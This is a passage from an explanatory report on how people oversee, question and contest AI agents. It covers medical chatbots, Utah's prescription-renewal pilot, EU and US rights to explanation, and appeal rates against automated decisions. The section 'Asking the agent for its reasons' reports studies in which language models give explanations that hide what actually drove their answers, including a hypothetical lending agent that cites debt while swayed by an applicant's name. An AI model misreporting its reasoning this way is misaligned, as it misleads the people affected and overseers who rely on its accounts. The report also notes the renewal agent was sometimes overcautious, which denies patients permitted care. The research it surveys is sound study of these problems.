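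The two studies used different measures, so this comparison is approximate. Each Norwegian doctor did only 69 to 312 procedures with AI, and a smaller loss of skill, or one that takes years to develop, remains possible. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden some loss. But AI might also help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that trainees who had started out with AI later performed better colonoscopies, although the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

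Colonoscopy is an imperfect comparison for agents because the doctors still did every examination themselves, with a computer pointing things out, whereas someone who delegates a task to an agent may do none of it. Agents could therefore erode skills faster, though a person who books two flights a year has little booking skill to lose.

In the programming experiment, frequent users of agents found as many silent defects as infrequent users, so there was no sign of erosion there either. But the experiment had 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and it did not follow anyone over time.

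The study does offer some evidence that people can improve. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They did not check more often, but when they produced evidence of a defect, they were more likely to recognise it, doing so in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Their confidence hardly changed.

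Every participant received feedback, so some of the gain could have come from practice instead. The results also revealed to participants that the tasks contained hidden errors, and one reported starting to suspect "a trap in the questions". Even so, this evidence of improvement is stronger than any evidence so far of a lasting loss of the skill to oversee agents.

Outside a laboratory, people rarely get such feedback. A guest whose agent books a flight that arrives too late will find out when she misses the ceremony. If the agent overlooks a cheaper direct flight, she will probably never know, and she will have no reason to check for one next time.

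## How patients use and question medical AI

A patient may never learn whether the medical advice she followed was right, because many illnesses get better or worse whatever she does. Her ability to question an AI also depends on who chose it.

*Critical AI Health Literacy as Liberation Technology* (Campos and Salmi, 2025), a commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, distinguishes tools that patients choose themselves, usually chatbots, from tools that health organisations deploy, such as software that takes notes during appointments or ranks patients by urgency. A patient with her own chatbot can read the whole conversation, ask anything, try a second model and ignore the advice. But she can't see how the model reached its answer, and HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records, doesn't cover commercial chatbots.

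When a clinic uses AI to handle a patient's case, the patient may see only the effects, such as a longer wait. Campos and Salmi describe most of these systems as largely opaque to patients. Patients can ask about the AI or object to it only if they know the clinic is using it, and even then the clinic may have no other way of handling their case.

The main experiments on patients' use of AI tested chatbots. The evidence on agents that act in a patient's care is much more limited, but Utah has published early results from an agent that renews prescriptions.

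### Using a chatbot to decide what to do

University of Oxford researchers tested chatbot advice in a randomised study, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to assess the problem and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a comparison group used their usual sources, according to Adlam's *LLM chatbots look smart in tests*.

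*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when researchers gave them medical scenarios directly, but the figure fell to 34.5% when members of the public used the same models. People with a chatbot also made no better decisions than the comparison group, according to *How AI Chatbots Pose Risks When used for Medical Advice* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

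The models evidently had the medical knowledge, so most of the loss happened in the conversation. In 30 exchanges that Bean and colleagues read closely, people often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect details, and the chatbot sometimes replied with misleading or wrong information, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2026). For example, someone who mentions a headache but not how suddenly it began could get sensible advice for the wrong illness. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop largely to what people told the models, but the 30 exchanges showed faults on both sides and are too few to establish how much each contributed.

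All three models date from spring 2024, which made them nearly two years old when the study appeared and several generations old now. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of their own, but they still depend on what the patient tells them. The participants were also acting out illnesses they did not have, so they may have had to guess at answers a real patient would know, such as how the pain feels. But their scenario gave them the important facts in writing, whereas real patients have to work out which facts matter.

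Breda and colleagues at Google tested a somewhat newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on people describing their own symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States talked to one of five versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked a series of questions before giving a final list of possible causes.

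The chatbot versions that interviewed people were on average 27.6% more accurate than the version that let people lead the conversation. When the chatbot asked the standard medical-history questions, its top five suggestions included the diagnosis from the participant's own clinician in about 78% of cases, compared with 72% when it chose its own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who read the same conversations made less accurate lists than the chatbot, but they could not ask questions of their own.

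Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list rather than what people decided to do after reading it, so their study did not repeat the Oxford experiment. Fewer than one in ten participants reported a clinician's diagnosis to compare the list with, and some of those reports may have been wrong. Still, the result suggests that better design could recover part of what the Oxford participants lost, because a patient doesn't need to know which symptoms matter if the chatbot asks about them. Breda and colleagues say that the major consumer chatbots do not require such an interview before they suggest a diagnosis.

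### Telling good medical advice from bad

A patient who describes her symptoms well still has to judge the answer. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied how people do this in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*). The MIT-led team took 150 questions that patients had posted on an online health platform, along with doctors' replies, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors rated the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

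The 2024 preprint *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* reports three experiments with about 100 people each. In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were just as confident when they were wrong. In the second, people rated answers without knowing who had written them.

| Who wrote the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
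|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and rated the low-accuracy AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the high-accuracy advice or the doctors' advice, with differences small enough to be chance.

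This may be partly because the AI wrote more clearly. The doctors' answers were quick forum replies, some of them hard to follow, and participants said they understood the AI's answers better. Trusting the clearer answer is a reasonable rule of thumb for patients, but it fails when a model writes equally clearly whether it is right or wrong.

"Low accuracy" also included answers that weren't clearly wrong. Each doctor chose "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether an answer was accurate, and an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as low accuracy. These doctors knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other doctors rated the AI's and the forum doctors' answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the answers that participants supposedly overtrusted may therefore have been reasonable.

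GPT-3 is also far older than any chatbot patients use today. The participants judged single answers to other people's questions, with no chance to ask for clarification and no illness of their own at stake. The 44% rate of poor answers doesn't apply to current models, but better models would not by themselves make people better at spotting the errors that remain.

### An agent that renews prescriptions

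Participants in these experiments could ignore the chatbot if they doubted it. An AI in Utah can send a prescription to a pharmacy. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive some rules for companies that want to test AI, signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the service started in January 2026. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes the system as an autonomous AI agent.

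The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI agent to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The drug must be on a list of 192 that treat conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The agent can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid.

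To renew a prescription, a patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The agent compares the details with a national prescription database and asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the agent approves it. If her case is complicated or the information conflicts, the agent passes her to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor's review.

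The agreement reduces routine review by doctors in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in phase two, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the agreement requires.

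Fierce Healthcare also reports results for the first five months, when the pilot was in phase one. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with about 66 and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the AI, which left about two renewals that neither doctor considered appropriate. The AI declined to approve the other 28 requests, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in about nine of them.

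Utah's summary for its medical board, *Healthcare AI*, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the figures are slightly biased in the AI's favor. Agreement with its renewals was 91% after the first review and 97% after the second. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the AI's score but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

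Utah has set a stricter standard for a second company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs. Doctors must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to a briefing from the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's figures would not meet either threshold. But if doctors agree with each other only about 90% of the time, they might not meet them either.

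A high agreement rate would also miss an important kind of error, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, the AI and the doctor could agree on an unsafe renewal. The Oxford participants often left out details like this. Doctronic's agent asks a fixed set of questions, which probably helps, as it did in the Google study. The prescription database may catch some omissions, and a patient's health record could reveal others. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to those records a condition of the pilot, and the state's summary for the board lists improved requirements for health records among its changes.

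After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the Office judged harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The safety record is also weak evidence of how safe the agent would be working alone, since a doctor had to authorise every prescription. Even 250 patients without a serious incident would be consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 80.

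The state also answered its critics mainly by pointing to doctors' review of every case. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed each renewal. That reason no longer applies after phase one, when doctors stop reviewing every renewal. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected to this part of the design, warning that human review would become occasional instead of continuous.

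By October 2026, Utah had nevertheless expanded the experiment to four such pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### Notice, consent and asking for a human

Patients in the Doctronic pilot learn more about the AI they are using than many patients whose clinics use AI. Before the agent discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share her data, and how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge this notice before continuing, and she must also consent to take part. Doctronic must keep the option of a human review on the screen.

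The required notice does not include how often doctors disagree with the AI or whether a doctor will check a patient's renewal before the pharmacy fills it. A patient who has heard that doctors supervise the pilot could easily assume that one has approved her prescription. That would be true in phase one but usually not in phase three.

She may also have trouble finding out what went wrong. The company must log the agent's decisions for review, but the agreement exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to create medical records and make them available to patients. Other privacy laws still apply, so she may have another way to get her data. But if the agent misunderstood an answer about side effects, the log might be the only place she could see the mistake.

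Human review is a real safeguard because a patient can use it without proving that the AI is wrong. But the doctor who reviews her case works with Doctronic, so the opinion is not independent. She could go to her own doctor instead, but that is harder in much of Utah. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who has run out of blood pressure pills could face a gap in treatment if she refuses the AI.

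Doctronic plans to count how often patients ask for a doctor and to survey their satisfaction, but neither measure will show whether patients understand how their renewals are checked. Few requests could mean that patients are content with the AI, that they missed the option, or that they thought a doctor was already involved. Asking a few patients to say who will check their renewal, and when, would be a better test of informed consent.

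Telling patients that an answer came from an AI may lower their trust in good answers without making them more wary of poor ones. In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly labelled answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when the label named a doctor alone. The label made no measurable difference to trust in low-accuracy answers. The experiment had only 100 participants, and it tested written advice, so patients may react differently to an agent that handles their own prescription.

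Patients may also want to know that AI is involved because they object to how a company will use their data or prefer to talk to a person about their health. They can act on either preference only if they are told. Utah's AI law also requires disclosure in some "high-risk" interactions, including those involving health data, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Disclosure can give patients a choice, but it does not equip them to judge the AI's work.

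### Whether chatbots strengthen patients against institutions

Campos and Salmi believe that patients can learn to make such judgements, a skill they call critical AI health literacy. It includes checking an AI's output for errors and bias, comparing several sources, and asking whose interests a system serves. They want patients to treat AI as a "thought partner" and to use their own AI to push back when health institutions' priorities conflict with patients' values, which they call algorithmic resistance.

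Their evidence is two cases from their own lives. Salmi took the drug ropinirole for restless legs syndrome, and her symptoms eventually got worse. Through an online patient group, she found newer guidelines that no longer recommended such drugs as a first treatment. She had GPT-4o condense the guidelines and studies into one page, which she sent to her doctor. The doctor, who had not known about the change, read the guidelines and agreed to move her to another treatment. Two months later she was sleeping better.

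Campos has a heart condition and an implanted defibrillator. When it needed replacing, his health system's new contracts excluded the brand that had worked well for him for 18 years. He used several AI tools to compare the devices and draft his complaint, and he reports this moved the decision towards what he wanted. Patients also use chatbots to write appeals against insurers' refusals.

Salmi and Campos used chatbots for very different tasks from those in the Oxford study, where people with chatbots did no better than people without them. The Oxford participants had to identify an unfamiliar problem from scratch. Salmi already had a diagnosis and a published guideline, and she used the chatbot to summarise documents that she and her doctor could check. Campos knew his device well and wanted help making a case. A chatbot is probably more useful for tasks like theirs, because the user knows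 what the answer should contain and someone else will examine it before anyone acts on it.

The study by Shekar and colleagues is a more serious problem for the argument. Critical literacy depends on noticing when an AI is wrong, and most participants accepted even the low-accuracy answers as valid. Campos and Salmi cite the study as a reason to teach critical literacy. That is fair, since nobody had trained the participants to check the answers, but neither experiment shows that training would work. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with AI literacy training also followed a language model's wrong advice.

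Two successes by the people making the argument also can't show how often the approach works. A patient who sends her doctor a persuasive but mistaken summary is unlikely to become a case study, and a less receptive doctor might have ignored Salmi's page. Campos and Salmi acknowledge that many patients lack the digital skills, money or internet access to use AI this way, and that individual skill can't correct structural inequality in health care. If confident and well-educated patients get most of the exceptions, patient-chosen AI could widen that inequality.

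Their approach also suits chatbots better than agents. Salmi could read the summary, correct it and decide whether to send it. When Doctronic's agent approves a prescription renewal, the patient has no draft to improve or argument to examine. She could ask a chatbot whether the drug is still right for her, but the approval gives her little reason to.

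## What people are told about automated decisions

Patients in the Doctronic pilot at least know that an AI is handling their renewal, but people whose bank uses software to assess them may not know that it does.

Suppose a woman in Vienna applies for an €8,000 loan and the bank refuses. The bank could tell her only that software assessed her application. It could also explain how the system works in general, for example that it scores people on their income and existing debts. Or it could explain her own refusal by telling her that, with an income of €30,000 and debts of €12,000, she scored 34 points and needed 40.

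A loan applicant who knows that software was involved can ask for a person to look at her application. A general description of how the software makes decisions lets her object to a factor the bank shouldn't use, such as her ethnicity. But suppose the bank's records show that she owes €12,000 because they still include a €2,000 debt she has repaid, and she would have got the loan with the correct figure of €10,000. She could discover this mistake only from the reasons for her own refusal or from the data the bank used.

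### What EU law entitles her to

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers all three kinds of information, but mainly for decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A bank can still make such a decision about an applicant if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Under Article 15, she can ask whether the bank makes such decisions and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

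A bank might, however, buy a score from a credit agency and have an employee sign the refusal. The agency could then say it made no decision, and the bank could say a person made it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a man credit based on his SCHUFA score, and he asked for the logic behind the score, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders give the score "a determining role" in granting credit, according to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

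If an employee weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 may not apply, and the applicant could lose the explanation that comes with it. She would have trouble finding out whether the employee did so, because she would get the same letter if the employee had approved the score without reviewing it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

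An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that the customer needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value that the agency had assigned to each factor, and other people's scores from the surrounding year for comparison. The CJEU ruled instead that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The complexity of the system did not excuse the agency from explaining it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

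The ruling strengthens the Viennese applicant's position, and she also has a separate right to check the data about her, which could reveal the repaid debt. But the phone customer won a final judgment in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her. An explanation that late is of little use to someone who needs a loan this month.

### A right that exists but cannot yet be used

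The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that applies even when a human took part in the decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have used the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list, and the decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). An employee's signature on a credit refusal would therefore not defeat a claim under Article 86.

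In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 was not one of them, and the provisions that were not postponed took effect on 2 August, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has no practical effect. The Commission gave this reasoning in slides about its original proposal, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), and it still holds because the final text keeps the same structure.

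The amended AI Act generally applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the rules start only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that kept an older scoring system unchanged might therefore owe applicants no explanation under Article 86, even in 2028. The GDPR would still apply. Article 86 covers only what other EU law does not already provide, and a contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited impact for this reason. It is probably most useful when a person makes the decision with an AI's help.

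Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). This covers a bank's chatbot but apparently not software that scores an application in the background. Under the Commission's guidelines, the rule also applies only when the interaction involves a natural person. If an applicant sends her own AI agent to deal with the bank's agent, the rule may not require anyone to tell her that the bank is using one.

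### The UK, California and Colorado

The UK has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Organisations can now generally automate significant decisions, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. If a decision had "no meaningful human involvement", they must give people information about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. People also keep the right to ask about the logic behind such decisions. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

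Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with California's new privacy rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Businesses must notify consumers beforehand, and consumers can later ask how the system used their data and what it produced. However, California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy statute, so many bank loan applicants will get little from these rules.

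Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. Organisations must notify people that they are using such technology. After an adverse decision, they must also provide a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role, and a simple way to request more information, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The law has special provisions for creditors, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Individuals cannot sue under it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026).

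| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can learn | Usable in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, including scores on which lenders rely heavily | That the decision was automated, and how the system used her data | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No, from December 2027 |
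| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A–22D | No meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and, on request, the logic | Yes |
| California regulations | Human judgement replaced or substantially replaced | Notice beforehand and, on request, the logic and outcome | No, from January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Materially influenced by the technology | Notice, then a description of the decision and the technology's role | No, from January 2027 |

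In the United States, a lender that refuses someone a loan must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require this whether a person or a computer made the decision. The applicant may therefore learn that her debts were too high without learning that software was involved.

### What would have changed the answer

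A counterfactual explanation gives reasons without disclosing a formula by describing what would have led to a different result, such as "you would have been approved if you had earned €33,000". In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU suggested that a national court could find this kind of information sufficient for a credit profile.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2018) proposed a method for finding such statements in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. It searches for the smallest change to a person's data that produces the desired outcome:

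arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the applicant's real data, x′ is a hypothetical version of it, f(x′) is the score the model would give that version, and y′ is the target score she needs. The squared term penalises hypothetical scores that miss the target, and d measures how much her data would have to change. The weight λ controls how much missing the target matters. In practice, a programmer raises λ until the hypothetical score is close enough to the target.

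Suppose the bank scores people with the formula 2 × income − 3 × debt + 10, with both amounts in thousands of euros. The Viennese applicant scores 60 − 36 + 10, or 34, and needs six more points.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell compare changes in income and debt by dividing each change by the median absolute deviation for that figure, which is the distance from the median within which half of all applicants fall. Suppose this is €8,000 for income and €4,000 for debt. The applicant could then reach 40 points in several ways.

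| Change | New score | Total change in euros | Distance, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn €3,000 more | 40 | 3,000 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Owe €2,000 less | 40 | 2,000 | 2/4 = 0.500 |
| Earn €1,500 more and owe €1,000 less | 40 | 2,500 | 1.5/8 + 1/4 = 0.438 |

The method picks the first row. With λ set to 1, it would stop at an income of €32,984, about 0.03 points short of the target, and a larger λ would bring the result closer to €33,000. If the programmer had compared the changes in plain euros, the method would have picked the second row. The "smallest" change depends on how the programmer chose to measure it, and it may not be the easiest to make. Paying off €2,000 could be much more realistic than getting a 10% raise.

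In this case, the method also hides the bank's mistake. An applicant who reads that she needed to earn €33,000 has no reason to check her debts. If she had read that she would have been approved with debts of €10,000, she would have seen the error at once, because that is what she owes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which would help here, but the bank would still choose which ones to show. If its model also penalised her neighbourhood, the bank could truthfully mention only her income. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) similarly object in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such methods leave decision-makers considerable power over what people learn.

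### When an agent reaches the decision

The formula assumes that the model receives a fixed set of inputs and always gives the same inputs the same score. An AI agent may choose its own inputs, so a change to one fact can change which other facts it gathers. Suppose the bank's agent reads the applicant's statements, requests a credit score, looks up her employer online and then recommends a refusal. If she had earned €33,000, it might have skipped the search or asked for a payslip.

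The result can also vary from run to run. If the agent approved her real application in two of ten runs and the version with the higher income in seven, the bank could say only that a higher income would have made approval more likely. The bank could reduce the variation by saving everything the agent had looked up and rerunning only its final judgement with a different income. That would show how the agent weighed the evidence it had, but not what else it would have looked for with that income. There is also no obvious way to measure how much a web page would have to change before the agent trusted the employer, whereas the difference between two incomes is easy to calculate.

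A full log wouldn't solve this. The CJEU has already ruled that describing every step is not an adequate explanation, and the 7,230-word log that Passi and Singh cite shows how long such a description can be. The bank would have to pick out the few steps that mattered. European regulators are unlikely to let it avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among several systems. Kowalski reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat AI systems whose joint output influences a decision as a single system.

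### Asking the agent for its reasons

Having the agent explain its own decision would be easier, since it could write a fluent paragraph about the applicant's debts in seconds, but that paragraph might not describe how it reached the decision. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates other text, by producing words that fit the context, and it does not necessarily have an accurate record of the computation that led to its answer.

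*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model's explanation of its answer did not match the method it had used. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found separate pathways working in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. The model got the right answer, but when the researchers asked how, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do.

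Such a mismatch matters more when people would object to the hidden influence. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sets of worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models were then more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions even when it was wrong, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the models also justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype. A lending agent could similarly be influenced by an applicant's foreign name but cite debt as the reason for its decision.

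Newer models that reason at length before answering did somewhat better but were still unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates may not apply to current agents. The results still show that a detailed account of a model's reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

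A bank can use counterfactuals to test an agent's explanation of its decision. If the agent's stated reason for refusing an applicant is her debts, the bank can reduce them in a copy of her file and run the agent again several times. If the refusals continue with lower debts but stop when the bank changes her name, the debt explanation was false or incomplete. Running this test requires access to the agent, which the applicant does not have.

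### Whether explanations help people spot mistakes

Even an accurate explanation helps only if people can use it to recognise a wrong decision. Most experiments suggest that explanations make people more willing to accept a machine's answer, whether or not it is right.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people, who answered factual questions using a language model's responses, some of which were wrong. When a response included an explanation, people relied on it more, whether or not it was correct. They relied less on wrong answers when the response also linked to sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, which gave them something to check.

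In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged more accurately when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

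An older experiment tested explanations closer to those a bank might give. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa and colleagues (2021) had people use a system that recommended insulin doses for diabetes. Some saw the rule behind each recommendation, some saw examples of similar situations, and some saw no explanation. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither kind of explanation improved their decisions, and both seemed to persuade people to follow wrong advice. The clearer agent records that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested had a similar drawback.

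All of these participants were judging advice. An applicant refused by a bank has more reason to look for a mistake, and she knows her own income and debts better than the bank does. So she may be much better than the participants at spotting wrong data, as long as the explanation includes the data. She is in a weaker position if the data are right but the rule is unfair, because she sees only her own case. Someone would have to compare many applicants to find out whether the bank treats people from her neighbourhood worse.

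BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wants explanations under Article 86 to let people "effectively challenge" AI decisions (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). The experiments suggest that a bank should not judge its explanations by customer satisfaction, since people can be satisfied with a persuasive explanation of a wrong decision. The bank could instead show volunteers a mix of correct and incorrect refusals, with their explanations, and count how many they sort correctly.

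### What developers publish about their agents

A bank that buys an agent also depends on what the agent's developer discloses. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and business tools, using public information and correspondence with developers. Most developers gave much more detail about what their agents could do than about how they had tested them for safety.

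Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a document describing a system's tests and risks. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. A report on the underlying language model is a poor substitute because an agent's risks also depend on its tools and permissions.

The Index also found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Some may do so anyway, and the EU's disclosure duty had not yet taken effect when the Index appeared. Developers may give business customers test results that they do not publish, but a member of the public who wanted to know how often a particular agent makes mistakes would usually have found no answer.

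## How people contest automated decisions and how often they succeed

If the Viennese applicant spots the repaid debt in her file, she still has to get the bank to correct it. Contestability is how far an affected person can challenge a decision and have it corrected. It depends partly on legal rights and partly on how many people use them.

### Four steps to a correction

An appeal corrects a wrong decision only if the affected person notices the decision, knows she can challenge it, files a challenge and wins. The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is therefore the product of four probabilities:

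P(corrected) = P(notices) × P(knows | notices) × P(files | knows) × P(wins | files)

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability covers only the people who completed the step before it.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses the claims of 1,000 travellers. If 90% of them notice the refusal, half of those know they can appeal, 20% of those file an appeal and 80% of those win, then 72 travellers (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 7.2%) get their refusals overturned and the other 928 don't receive the money they are owed.

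If everyone who appealed with a good case won, the number of successful appeals would rise only from 72 to 90. If the insurer made appealing so easy that 40% filed instead of 20%, the number would double to 144. An insurer can therefore truthfully advertise that most appeals succeed while correcting few of its errors.

The formula does not include time. A patient who needs a place in a nursing home may not be able to wait two months, as a traveller can for the price of a hotel room.

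### Algorithms in health insurance

The best figures on these steps come from US health insurance. Insurers often require prior authorization, so a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. Software can approve routine requests, flag doubtful ones for a clinician, or predict how much care a patient will need. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, told private Medicare insurers that they could use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions but had to base each decision on the patient's own circumstances.

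A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest of those insurers, concerns a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements. UnitedHealth has said the tool guides staff but does not make coverage decisions.

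Both accounts could be partly true. If a physician signs every refusal but nearly always follows the software's prediction, the software largely determines the result even though a human formally makes the decision. The EU's top court faced a similar problem with credit scores in the SCHUFA case.

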